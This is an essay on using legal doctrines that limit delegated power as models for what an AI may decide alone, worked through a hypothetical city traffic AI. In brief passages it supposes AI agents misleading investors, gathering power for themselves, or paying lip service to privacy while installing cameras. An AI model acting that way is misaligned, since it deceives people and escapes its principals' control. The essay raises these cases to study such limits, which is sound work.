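# Nondelegation and major-questions doctrines as models for limiting what an AI may decide

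## General mandates and the legal limits on them

Legislatures usually put a public body in charge of carrying out a statute and leave it a good deal to decide. Constitutional law in several countries limits how much they may leave. In the United States, the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its power to make law. Under the major-questions doctrine, courts will not read a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. Germany's essentiality doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*) requires parliament itself to decide essential matters, especially those concerning fundamental rights. The European Union has a similar doctrine.

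People now give broad instructions to AI systems too, and a recent proposal would use these legal doctrines as a model for deciding which choices an AI may not make based only on a broad instruction. The doctrines are well documented, but the proposal is new and largely untested. A court's reasons for holding a public body to its statute are not yet reasons for any particular limit on an AI.

### Principals, agents and mandates

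A principal is a person or body that hands a decision to someone else. The agent is whoever decides or acts on the principal's behalf, and may be a person, an AI, or a government agency (a public body with powers given by statute). The law of agency, despite its name, is private law and covers what any agent may do for a principal.

A general mandate is a broad instruction that states a goal and leaves the choice of measures to the agent. The principal hands over more power if the agent also has decision authority, which means its decisions take effect without anyone else's approval. Software that changes traffic lights by itself has some decision authority, while software that ranks road schemes for a mayor has none. Subdelegation is when an agent passes its power on to another agent. A reserved decision is one that the agent may not settle under its general mandate, though it can still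 study the matter and recommend an answer.

### Why principals keep mandates broad

Principals write general mandates because they lack the time, knowledge and foresight to list every measure. In his concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about subsidies for communications services, Justice Brett Kavanaugh traces the practice to the first Congress. In 1790 Congress could not list future inventions, so it let three senior officials grant patents for whatever they found "sufficiently useful and important". The Court gave the general reason in two 1935 decisions, saying that complex conditions involve "a host of details" that a national legislature cannot handle directly.

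Justices on opposite sides of the later dispute over delegation share this premise. Justice Elena Kagan, in a 2022 dissent quoted in Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), wrote that "Congress knows what it doesn't and can't know when it drafts a statute" and therefore gives an expert government agency broad power. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wants tighter limits, agrees in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the case on the President's import tariffs. He writes that few written instruments can anticipate every eventuality, and that principals sometimes use broad language to allow for that.

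Legislators also have less flattering reasons for leaving statutes vague. In the Brookings commentary, two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) who took part in negotiations over a major 1996 telecommunications statute recall that the statute's ambiguities were essential to getting the votes. Judge Neomi Rao mentions the wish to avoid responsibility for difficult choices in *Article I, Section 1*, a commentary on the Constitution by Rao and the Yale law professor William Eskridge. When the wording is vague for reasons like these, the principal has left a real question open, and an agent who answers it is doing more than filling in a detail.

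### How an agent oversteps

An agent with a general mandate may decide something the principal never meant to delegate. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) proposes borrowing from administrative law for delegation to AI, and describes two problems that make government agencies hard to supervise. "Information asymmetry" means that the agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it. "Preference divergence" means that its aims have drifted from its public purpose, perhaps because an industry has captured it. Each is a problem alone, and together they give a supervisor reason to worry but little means of checking. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during deliberations over a technical case on emissions.

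Gorsuch emphasizes motive. Agents can exploit loose wording for their own benefit, and he thinks executive officials have strong incentives to do so. But an agent can overstep without bad intent, as in an example from Justice Amy Coney Barrett that Gorsuch takes up in *Learning Resources*. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says "make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The children have fun, so the trip fits the parent's words.

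Both justices think the babysitter has probably gone too far, but for different reasons. Barrett relies on common sense about what the parent meant. Gorsuch relies on a standing norm that anyone who exercises delegated authority needs clear permission to do something extraordinary, and he finds that norm in agency law that predates modern government agencies. In an 1827 English case, a principal had given his agent power to act "generally for him and in his name", and the agent accepted certain debts on his behalf. The court read the document strictly and held that it gave the agent no power to do so.

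### Congress, government agencies and courts

In the US federal system, Congress makes statutes by passing bills through both chambers, subject to the President's veto. Under those statutes, government agencies such as the FCC write binding rules, decide individual cases and investigate violations. They have only the regulatory power that Congress has given them. A firm or citizen harmed by a rule can challenge it in court, where judges compare the rule with the statute. Caputo explains that since a 2024 decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of the law.

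The President's veto makes a mistaken grant of power hard to undo. Gorsuch points out that a private principal whose agent oversteps can withdraw the agent's authority for the future. Once a court has read a doubtful statute as giving the President a power, Congress can take it back only by passing a new statute, which the President can veto. This difficulty is part of the American case for strict limits, but a company that can rewrite its AI's instructions in an afternoon does not face it, at least not in the same form.

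### May the power be given, and was it given?

Article I of the Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine judges infer that Congress may not pass that power on. Congress may grant discretion only if the statute contains an intelligible principle to guide its use. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that judges usually look for the general policy that the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. They almost always find both. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, the Court has struck down a statute on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, in decisions that also conceded that Congress cannot deal with every detail. American case law therefore contains very few examples of a power too broad to delegate. Eskridge concludes from this record that the United States really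 has a *delegation* doctrine, under which Congress may hand over lawmaking authority and courts hold the recipient to the limits that Congress set. Rao instead sees a failure by judges to enforce a principle that she considers essential to the constitutional order.

Under the major-questions doctrine, a court asks whether Congress actually gave an agency the power it claims. Judges presume that Congress makes major policy decisions itself, so an agency claiming the power to make one must point to clear authorization, meaning wording that grants the particular power expressly enough that nobody has to infer it from general terms. The Court has used the doctrine against measures including a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. The doctrine's current strength is disputed. In *Learning Resources*, six of the nine justices held that the statute the President invoked did not authorize his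 tariffs, but only three of the six relied on the major-questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the ruling. Justice Gorsuch draws nearly the opposite lesson, writing that the doctrine's old critics have now all but endorsed it.

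The two doctrines are easy to confuse because judges connect both with Article I and a single broad statute can raise both. Two hypothetical statutes show the difference. Suppose Congress enacted that the President may make whatever laws on housing he thinks best. The authorization would be clear, but the grant would still fail under the nondelegation doctrine, because Congress may not write what Kavanaugh, quoting Gorsuch, calls a "blank check to legislate". Now suppose Congress passed a housing statute with a definite policy and firm boundaries, and an agency relied on a general phrase in it to claim control over every rent in the country. The statute would be valid, but the agency's claim would fail under the major-questions doctrine unless some clause clearly granted that control.

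The two doctrines also have different consequences. When a court finds a forbidden delegation, it strikes down the grant of power, and Congress must then supply the missing guidance or keep the power. Under the major-questions doctrine, a court that finds no clear authorization sets aside only the government agency's action and leaves the statute in place. Congress can revive the measure by naming the power in a new statute. In Kavanaugh's view, the major-questions doctrine and the end of judicial deference have together removed much of the worry about broad delegations, which makes a lenient nondelegation test easier to accept.

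### From government agencies to AI

Courts could use the major-questions doctrine to strike down AI rules that a government agency makes under a broadly worded statute, as Brookings warned in 2023. Using the two doctrines as models for limiting an AI's own authority is a separate and much less explored idea. The nondelegation doctrine binds Congress, and the major-questions doctrine governs how courts read federal statutes, so neither legally binds a city or a company that instructs an AI, though it might borrow the pair of questions. Caputo calls his own comparison preliminary and grants that administrative law does not fit many of the problems in governing AI.

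If such limits turn out to work, they could already apply to many uses of AI in government. According to Caputo, US agencies listed 3,611 uses in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact." But a system can be listed without having any authority to decide, and many may only inform an official who then decides.

### A city and its traffic

An invented example shows the problem on a small scale. A city of 500,000 people tells an AI to "keep traffic safe and moving at reasonable cost" and gives it a budget of 40 million a year. The city is the principal, the AI is the agent, and the instruction is a general mandate. The AI considers five measures:

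- **A:** retiming 300 traffic signals
- **B:** closing one street for a weekend
- **C:** cutting the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h across the whole city
- **D:** a daily charge on driving into the centre, which would raise 60 million a year
- **E:** cameras that identify faces, at a cost of 1 million

Somebody could defend each of these measures as a way to keep traffic safe or moving, much as the babysitter could defend the rollercoasters. The instruction mentions none of them, so a strict reader who required the city to name each measure would rule out all of them, including the signals. There is no obvious way to sort them by the money involved either. The cameras would cost one fortieth of the annual budget, while the charge would raise one and a half times that budget.

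Both American questions apply here. The first is whether a city should ever let an AI decide to charge drivers, however carefully it words the permission. The second is whether this city did so in these eight words. Both become pressing once the AI has decision authority and can put the charge into effect itself, rather than only proposing measures for the council to vote on.

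## Deciding what the limit should protect

Before the city can sort the five measures, it needs to know why it would keep any of them from its AI. Lawyers who defend the American doctrines usually give one of three reasons: voters must be able to punish whoever makes a decision, coercive rules need the consent of the people they bind, or such rules should be hard to make. A vote in Congress serves all three purposes, so American lawyers have seldom had to choose among them. Someone writing a limit for an AI must choose, because each reason leads to a different list of reserved decisions.

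### Votes on the record

David Schoenbrod, a law professor who had earlier litigated for an environmental group, argued in his 1993 book *Power Without Responsibility* that elected representatives must themselves vote on the rules that restrict people, so that voters can hold them accountable. Douglas Ginsburg reviewed the book in *Delegation Running Riot*, and Schoenbrod (1999) defended the argument against his critics in *Delegation and Democracy*. Voters control a government by removing representatives who chose badly, and they can do that only if they know who chose what. Article I lets them find out by allowing one fifth of the legislators to force a recorded vote. A legislator who leaves the hard part of a law to a government agency avoids a recorded vote on it, so he can claim credit for the goal and let the agency take the blame for the burdens.

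Schoenbrod's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. He says it passed almost unanimously because nearly every member could vote for both clean air and jobs. One of the few provisions that members fought over required makers of new cars to cut three pollutants by ninety percent, and he considers it the only part of the statute that set an actual rule. The Act left much of the rest to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which then took years too long to act against leaded gasoline, a danger to young children. Schoenbrod is convinced that Congress would have acted sooner if it could not have passed the problem to an agency, so his complaint is not only that agencies regulate too much.

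Like the Clean Air Act, the city's instruction sets goals that are easy to vote for, in this case traffic that is safe and moving at reasonable cost. But a councillor who votes for a daily charge will get complaints from drivers.

Neither an AI nor the official who drafts a traffic order has a term of office or can be voted out. In both cases, Schoenbrod's argument therefore constrains the council, whose members would have to vote on the charge under their own names. The AI would have to stop before the hard choice and hand it back to them with the cost to drivers clearly stated. It would not be enough for councillors to approve the AI's recommendation in a batch with forty others. Schoenbrod describes members of Congress handling spending that way, lumping thousands of items together and voting on them wholesale.

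In one respect an AI may be easier to hold to account than an official. The city can publish the AI's instructions, compare this month's version with last month's and change them the same day, and nobody can do that with an official's motives. Caputo argues that overseers need "scrutability", meaning that they can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. He treats this as a precondition of accountability, not as accountability itself. Publishing clear instructions does not by itself make the AI's decisions understandable. A driver could read the city's eight words and still not know why the AI preferred a charge to a lower speed limit.

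### Do voters need the votes?

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, has defended broad delegation of political decisions to administrators since *Prodelegation* (1985). In a later book, which Schoenbrod quotes at length, Mashaw doubts that voters learn much from specific votes. Voters have to predict how a representative will act on questions nobody has raised yet, and a general leaning, such as being pro-labor or pro-business, is a better guide than a vote on one clause of one bill. If voters dislike delegation itself, they can punish legislators for it. Mashaw adds that legislators can hide behind detail as easily as behind vagueness, since few citizens could follow the technical pages of the Clean Air Act.

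Schoenbrod agrees that voters do not read statutes. He thinks they learn about hard choices from newspaper reports of fights over amendments, and that a vague bill gives legislators nothing to fight over. He also accuses Mashaw of confusing detail with decision. The Clean Air Act runs to hundreds of pages but still leaves most of the duties for the EPA to settle. The same point applies to AI with little change. A city could write forty pages on how its AI must model traffic, consult residents and format its reports, and still leave the charge undecided.

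Mashaw also argues that delegation can make government more responsive. An agency with a broad statute can change course when voters elect a new President, while a detailed statute binds it until Congress acts. Before she became a justice, Elena Kagan similarly argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that presidential direction of agencies advances accountability. Schoenbrod replies that responsiveness is different from responsibility. The President does not have to sign an agency's rules and can disown them, and voters also judge a President on war, foreign affairs and much else. A member of Congress can lose a seat over one local issue, because the margin shifts by ten points if five percent of the voters switch to the challenger.

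An AI would sharpen this dispute. Suppose the traffic system polled residents every night and adjusted its measures by morning. It might follow public opinion more closely than any council has, and on Mashaw's account that would count in its favor. Schoenbrod's objection would remain, because the result would not have been endorsed or opposed by anyone residents can remove from office.

Mashaw has a mathematical argument as well, based on Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. Imagine three councillors who must choose between a lower speed limit, a charge and doing nothing. They rank the options like this:

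| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Speed limit | Charge | Nothing |
| Two | Charge | Nothing | Speed limit |
| Three | Nothing | Speed limit | Charge |

By two votes to one, the speed limit beats the charge, the charge beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats the speed limit. Majority voting can cycle through these options forever, and Mashaw sees delegation as a way to stop it. Schoenbrod answers that, in studies of Congress, members fall along a line from liberal to conservative, and preferences ordered that way do not produce cycles. A city council's preferences about traffic might not fit on a single line. But if the council is stuck, whoever tells the AI how to break the deadlock has in effect chosen the winner, so the council would need to vote on that instruction too.

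Other scholars doubt the focus on elections. Stephanopoulos, in *Discounting Accountability*, disputes the claims about electoral accountability on which courts have rested this doctrine and several others. *The Myth of Accountability* goes further and argues that the only coherent concept of accountability is a bureaucratic one, which would suit an AI under supervision. Johnson (2024) calls the Supreme Court inconsistent because the justices who complain that agencies escape the voters have also abandoned review of partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor one party. Her criticism also matters for the city, because if its councillors sit in safe seats, a recorded vote on the charge shows residents whom to blame but leaves them little means of acting on it.

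### Consent to being bound

Mathew McCubbins, a political scientist, traces the argument from legitimacy to the theory of the social contract. On this theory, a government may coerce people only with their consent, which they give through an elected legislature, so unelected officials should have as little discretion as possible. Thomas Jefferson's followers therefore wanted Congress to write concrete and specific statutes. A related premise comes from John Locke. On the usual reading, set out in *Reports of the Nondelegation Doctrine's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Alexander and Prakash, 2003), the people gave their legislature the power to make laws but never authorized it to pass that power on.

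Consent is different from accountability, though the two are easy to confuse because elections provide both. If every councillor votes for the charge on the last day before retirement, voters can't punish any of them. The charge still binds residents in the ordinary way, because the people who elected the councillors were represented when the council decided.

An AI cannot meet this requirement by being good at its job, because even an accurate prediction that most residents would accept a charge is not their agreement to it. Schoenbrod makes a similar point about expert agencies when he contrasts government "for the people" with government "by the people". The AI can still do much of the work. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that AI systems can already draft legislation and even constitutions, and he expects future systems that make and enforce law to unsettle theories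 that ground its legitimacy in human origins. A council that adopts an AI's draft supplies the human act on which those theories rely, though less fully if its members do not understand what they are adopting.

Posner and Vermeule (2002) take a more radical position in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine*, arguing that a statute granting authority never transfers legislative power. An official who acts within the terms of a statute, however broad, is executing it, which is what the executive branch exists to do. If they are right, nobody needs to ask whether the people consented to a transfer, because no transfer took place. By the same reasoning, an AI that imposes a charge within its mandate is only carrying out that mandate.

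David Froomkin (2024), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive*, answers that an official can act within a statute's terms only if those terms exclude something. When a grant is so vague that no court could tell whether an action falls within it, the action does not follow from any choice the legislature made. He adds that a statute that read "the President shall exercise the legislative power" would plainly violate Article I. This seems a fair reply, but it supports a weaker limit than Schoenbrod wants. It requires only that a mandate have boundaries, and a council could draw them very wide.

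Not everyone thinks representation is the only source of legitimacy. In *Beyond Accountability*, Lisa Schultz Bressman argues that lawyers have fixated on political accountability and overlooked arbitrary decision-making, which also makes an agency illegitimate. An AI has a better chance of avoiding arbitrariness than of being representative. It could give reasons for each measure and treat similar streets alike, and the city could test whether it does. A limit based on arbitrariness might therefore loosen as systems get better, but one based on representation would not, because an AI cannot become representative by improving.

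### Making rules hard to make

Justice Gorsuch gave the best-known modern statement of the argument from liberty in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The statute at issue let the Attorney General decide whether people convicted of sex offences before it passed had to register under it. In a passage Froomkin quotes, Gorsuch warns that if laws did not need the approval of representatives from across the country, in two chambers, and the President's signature, legislation would risk becoming "nothing more than the will of the current President". He writes that laws one person could declare would be numerous, lack wide agreement, and be unlikely to protect minorities or give people stability and fair notice. He assumes that every coercive rule takes away some freedom, so a slow procedure that can block a rule at several points is valuable because it stops most of them.

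The volume of agency rules lends this some support. *In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Capozzi, 2025) cites an estimate that Congress passes roughly 200 to 400 laws a year, while federal agencies adopt about 3,000 to 5,000 final rules. Many of those rules are presumably minor, so the count is a poor measure of how much they restrict freedom.

Schoenbrod describes how delegation reverses the burden of action. Under Article I, people who want a new rule must assemble the votes for it. Once an agency can make the rule, it stands unless Congress votes to repeal it, so either chamber can preserve it by doing nothing. In the 1990s, Congress created a fast procedure for repealing agency rules. Agencies issued thousands of rules in the first eighteen months, but the Senate voted on only one and the House on none. Schoenbrod concludes that legislators avoid responsibility, but they also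 knew that President Clinton could veto a repeal of his own agencies' rules, which was reason enough not to attempt one.

For an AI, this rationale makes the timing of the council's approval decisive. If the council must approve a measure before it takes effect, drivers are not bound by it while the council doubts or delays. They are bound if the AI's measures stand until the council objects. The AI's speed makes this second arrangement worse. Officials need weeks to write a rule, but a capable system could issue and revise rules daily, leaving drivers with neither stability nor notice. A city can restore some of the delay by requiring two signatures or a month's wait, but that would not recreate Gorsuch's procedure. Bicameralism slows legislation by making people with different interests agree, while a waiting period represents no one's interests. Delay also does harm when the rule would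 have saved lives.

The review essay *Revitalizing the Nondelegation Doctrine* describes proposals by two of the doctrine's supporters to confine it to rules that bind private people. Jonathan Adler would first ask whether Congress empowered officials to run the government's own business or to regulate private conduct. A postmaster could then freely choose a post office's opening hours but not the size of everyone's mailbox. John Harrison would exempt the management of government property, because an official who looks after a public forest is acting like a landlord. Their proposals would leave an AI free to run much of a city's internal business, including work that costs far more than the city's whole traffic budget.

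### One office with too much power

Froomkin thinks that advocates of a stricter nondelegation doctrine have mistaken its purpose. He argues that it exists to stop power from concentrating outside Congress, above all in the President, and that the spread of specialized agencies shows it has worked. He sees three important differences between agencies and the President. Each agency has a limited field, so a large policy needs the cooperation of several. Agencies must follow procedures and give reasons, and courts review their actions more closely than the President's. Finally, a President has the incentive and the political strength to take legal risks that an agency would usually avoid.

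Froomkin says that an instruction to "do this job well" leaves wide discretion but still confines the agent to the job, and that the breadth of the job matters more than the vagueness of the wording. By that measure, the city's instruction is better than it looks, because it is vague about means but fairly definite about the subject. The danger would grow if the city also put the same AI in charge of the police, the schools and the budget, even with longer and more careful instructions for each.

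Froomkin also relies on people who refuse orders. Officials can resign, as several heads of the Justice Department did when President Nixon ordered them to fire the prosecutor investigating him, or they can drag their feet until the leadership changes. An AI that does what it is told offers no such resistance, so it concentrates power in whoever writes its instructions. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does. Kolt adds that programmers are now beginning to cede that authority to AI agents that pursue goals independently. From Froomkin's point of view, this is hardly more reassuring, because such agents may gather power for themselves.

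American law has recently moved away from Froomkin's position. Caputo reports that in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the President. He reads the decision as an attempt to make government easier to understand by putting responsibility in one visible place. The ruling weakens Froomkin's case but does not defeat it, because he had already argued that divided departments restrain a President even when he can fire the people who run them. The ruling also shows how sharply accountability and dispersal of power can conflict. Putting a city's AI under the mayor would give residents a single person to blame, but a city that feared concentrated power would avoid it.

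### A company's AI

Most of the arguments above apply poorly to a private company, which exercises no legislative power when its AI sets prices, cancels orders or reroutes vans. Customers did not elect the company's managers, but they consent by buying and can usually withdraw that consent by going elsewhere. The liberty argument, by contrast, concerns rules that people must obey whether or not they agreed to them.

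Kolt describes a startup whose founder has AI agents research the market, build a prototype and prepare an investor pitch without human oversight. The agents could break a website's terms of service or mislead investors with glowing forecasts. Both would be serious, but contract, fraud and intellectual property law provide the remedy, and a constitutional theory of representation adds nothing to it. The founder still has good reason to reserve some decisions, as does the parent in Justice Barrett's babysitter example, because doing so helps keep the agent faithful to the principal. Limits set for that reason protect the founder but don't protect outsiders.

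Ownership does not settle the matter, though. Froomkin notes that the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, a passenger railroad with a partly private structure, as a governmental entity when it set standards jointly with a federal regulator. If the city hired a company to run its traffic AI, the daily charge would still bind drivers, and they would have the same claim to a recorded vote. Harder cases fall between these two, such as a firm that owns the only bridge into town or supplies the same traffic system to two hundred cities. Such a firm formally exercises no public power. Someone persuaded by Froomkin might still worry about it, but would be extending his argument well beyond Congress and the President.

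### The charge and the cameras

Decision D, the daily charge, is an easy case for Schoenbrod. The council must vote on it, because every driver would get a bill and look for someone to blame, and the councillors would gladly blame the AI. Decision E, the face-recognition cameras, is harder. Schoenbrod counts on the people a law burdens to know about it and complain, but the cameras are cheap, nobody would be billed for them, and they might go unnoticed for years. To hold the councillors accountable for the cameras, the city would have to publish the proposal as well as put it to a vote.

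If consent is the reason for the limit, a council vote may not be enough for either measure. Many people who drive into the centre live outside the city and can't vote for its council, yet they would pay the charge and pass the cameras. The city would then have to leave both decisions to a regional or national legislature, or find another way to give those people a say.

If the limit protects liberty, Adler's and Harrison's narrower version would still let the AI install the cameras, because they are city equipment on city property and installing them doesn't require anyone to do anything. The limit might not cover even the charge, if a court saw it as a landlord's fee for using the city's own roads. To cover the cameras, a drafter has to define liberty by people's fundamental rights rather than by whether a rule orders them to do something.

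Someone who shares Froomkin's fear of concentration would look at what each measure gives the AI. The charge would bring in more than the AI's annual budget, so an AI that could spend the proceeds would no longer depend on the council for money. The cameras would give a traffic system a record of who went where, which the police would like to have. The city could reduce both dangers without reserving either decision outright, by paying the charge into its general funds and barring the system from storing or sharing identities. Under Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, neither measure would be off limits in principle, and the remaining question would be whether the city's eight words cover a charge and a set of cameras.

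## Writing the mandate

Determining whether the city's eight words cover a charge or a set of cameras requires first deciding how much a mandate must contain. American courts have addressed that question with the intelligible-principle test since 1928. The test applies to what Congress wrote, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that an agency can't fix a statute that lacks an intelligible principle by choosing to limit its own power.

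### What a court looks for

A judge first uses ordinary interpretation to work out what the statute tells the agency to do, then checks whether it sets a general policy and boundaries. A boundary may limit the people an agency regulates, the means it uses or the amount it collects. Congress often sets one by letting an official act only after finding a particular fact, such as that a foreign producer has lower costs than an American one. Judges have long accepted such statutes because the legislature has already decided what follows from the fact. But according to Whittington and Iuliano's *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2017), whether an official is finding a fact or making law may depend simply on how the judge describes the case.

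In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeats a requirement from a 1941 decision that the standards must let courts and the public find out whether the agency has followed the law. A city could test its own draft by giving several people the text and a list of measures, then seeing whether they agree on which measures the text allows.

Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court contrasted an agency that defines a "country elevator", a kind of grain store, with one whose rules affect the whole national economy. Justice Gorsuch also accepts this sliding scale. He would give an agency wide leeway to design a tax stamp but want far more detailed instructions for regulating an entire industry. The justices have never explained how to measure the power or the guidance, so the scale helps to compare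 two statutes but doesn't show how much guidance is enough.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case points out that Kavanaugh and Gorsuch would both accept broader grants of power to the President in foreign affairs, where the Constitution already gives him powers of his own. A city's AI has no powers of its own, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

### From tariffs to air quality

The intelligible-principle test takes its name from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the President raise or lower it by up to half, but only to equalize the costs of production at home and abroad. The Court upheld the arrangement, holding that Congress does not delegate unlawfully if it lays down "an intelligible principle" for whoever fixes the rates (quoted in Postell 2022, *The Myth of the State Nondelegation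 Doctrines*). Later courts kept the phrase but approved much looser statutes.

The two provisions that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935 both came from the National Industrial Recovery Act. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the President could ban the transport of certain petroleum products, but Congress had given him no criterion for deciding whether or when to do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, he could approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade in the country, and had approved one for live poultry. Congress had stated only broad aims, such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy, and had put few restrictions on what a code could contain. A drafter can therefore go wrong by granting a narrow power without saying when to use it, or by granting a broad power with only general aims to guide it.

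Since then the Court has accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, because the rest of each statute narrowed what those phrases could mean. *Whitman* concerned a provision of the Clean Air Act that required the EPA to set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court had held that the provision, as the EPA interpreted it, was an unconstitutional delegation. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading "requisite" to mean neither lower nor higher than necessary. That reading does limit the EPA, but only loosely, because if a pollutant does some harm at any concentration, the agency still has to choose how much harm to accept.

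In *Gundy* (2019), the case about registering people for earlier sex offences, four justices upheld the statute by reading it narrowly. They read it as requiring the Attorney General to register these people as soon as feasible, rather than letting him choose whether to register them. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but signalled that he was willing to reconsider the Court's whole approach. Gorsuch's dissent proposed stricter limits drawn from older cases. Congress would make the policy, and could then let officials fill in details, find the facts on which the policy depends, or carry out tasks that already belong to their own branch.

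### Sufficient for what?

*Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, shows most clearly how much can depend on one word in a statute. A 1996 statute requires telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes services for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC, helped by a private administrator, divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue. If the resulting rate is 25 percent, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue must pay $25 million, and may pass the cost on to its customers. The statute sets no rate or maximum, but requires the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the programs.

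A nonprofit called Consumers' Research, together with a carrier and several consumers, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress must specify a number when it imposes a tax. They also read "sufficient" as setting only a minimum, which would let the FCC collect as much as it liked. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that an amount is sufficient when it is adequate or necessary for a purpose, so collecting twice as much as the programs need would break the law, as would collecting too little. She gave the example of someone who asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people and receives 500 boxes of pizza.

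The ceiling limits the FCC only if the purpose is fixed as well. If the FCC could make the programs as lavish as it wished, it could collect a "sufficient" sum for any of them. Kagan therefore examined what the money may buy, and found that Congress had named the beneficiaries and had limited the subsidies to services that are affordable, that are essential to education, health or safety, and that a substantial majority of residential customers already have. These criteria stay the same, but the services may change with technology, since a promise of a landline in every home would have become obsolete.

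Kagan gave three reasons for not requiring a number. The Court had already refused to apply a special rule to taxes, in *J.W. Hampton* and again in 1989. Such a rule would also endanger many other statutes, including the one that lets the Federal Reserve Board charge its banks enough to cover its expenses. Finally, a number may limit nothing, since a law letting the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion would pass the challengers' test but leave the FCC almost completely free.

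Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Alito, said he was applying the same test, but that taxation is so great a power that Congress must at least set the rate or perhaps cap the total. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency tax people within the country unless Congress had set the rate. He answered the $5 trillion example by saying that Congress would never pass such a tax, because every member would have to explain a vote for it. Gorsuch therefore sees the number as useful partly because of its effect on legislators, which is close to Schoenbrod's argument for recorded votes.

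The two sides also disagreed about whether the ceiling had held in practice. Gorsuch pointed out that the carriers' rate had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent, although he granted that this was partly due to shrinking long-distance revenue. Spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan measured spending from a year later, when the new programs were fully running, and found a rise from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her baseline seems fairer for judging whether the FCC had expanded the programs beyond what Congress set up. But her figures can't show that the statute caused the restraint, since the FCC may have preferred modest programs.

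For someone drafting instructions to an AI, the most useful part of the case is the dispute over the word "consider". The statute says that the FCC "shall consider" the extent to which a service meets the criteria. For many years the FCC took this to mean that it had to think about each criterion but did not have to satisfy them all. Kagan read every criterion as mandatory, and Gorsuch accused her of rewriting the statute to save it. An AI told to consider residents' privacy could satisfy the FCC's reading by writing a careful paragraph about it, and then install the cameras anyway. A court can supply a narrower reading, as in *Gundy* and in this case, but the AI might act on the broad reading long before anyone corrects it.

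### How often courts strike statutes down

The Supreme Court's two invalidations give a misleading picture of American law because most of these disputes arose in the states. Whittington and Iuliano collected 2,506 challenges that federal courts and state supreme courts decided between the founding and 1940. The courts struck down all or part of the statute in 421 of them, or about 17 percent. State courts accounted for nine tenths of those invalidations. They ruled against the statute in 24 percent of challenges before 1880 and 17 percent afterwards. Federal courts upheld every statute in the few cases they heard before 1880 and ruled against the statute in 12 percent of challenges after that.

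The rate also varied with who had received the power:

| Recipient of the power | Challenges that succeeded, to 1940 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | 13% |
| Local governments | 15% |
| Voters, by referendum | 17% |
| Chief executives | 20% |
| Courts | 21% |
| Others, including private companies and neighboring property owners | 29% |

Agencies did best, which counts against the view that judges once used the doctrine mainly to restrain them. Whittington and Iuliano conclude that there was never a golden age of strict enforcement for modern judges to restore. Their second article, *The Nondelegation Doctrine* (Iuliano and Whittington, 2017), examined more than a thousand further challenges from 1940 to 2015, according to the dates in Ballotpedia's summary. It found that the doctrine had disappeared in the federal courts, while state courts had become more willing to use it.

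These figures cover only challenged statutes, so they can't show how many legislators wrote more carefully because they expected a challenge, or how many bad statutes nobody took to court.

Two of the state cases show how unpredictable the results could be. In 1913, New Hampshire's highest court let a board of health make "all necessary rules and regulations" against unhealthy conditions in the food trade. Twenty years later, the Iowa Supreme Court rejected a law that let a highway commission make any rules it thought necessary for traffic safety on state roads. The Iowa judges thought the legislature had done little more than name a subject. If that were enough, they reasoned, the legislature would have nothing left to do but "meet and create boards". The city's instruction to its AI looks much like the Iowa law.

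In *Decoding Nondelegation After Gundy*, Walters argues from the experience of state courts that a new, stricter test would not much change how judges treat delegation, contrary to the common expectation. If he is right, a city gains little by announcing that its AI must follow an "intelligible principle" and has to write down what that principle is.

### An exact objective

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning should meet the test easily. Anyone who builds a machine-learning system has to write an objective function, a formula that scores possible results so that the software can search for the best score. Software can't maximize the public interest until somebody has expressed it in numbers. An objective function is therefore more exact than the principles in most statutes, and a court that accepts "just and reasonable" would have little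 ground for rejecting it.

Suppose the city gave its traffic system this score, which the system must make as low as possible:

*J* = *aI* + *bD* + *C*

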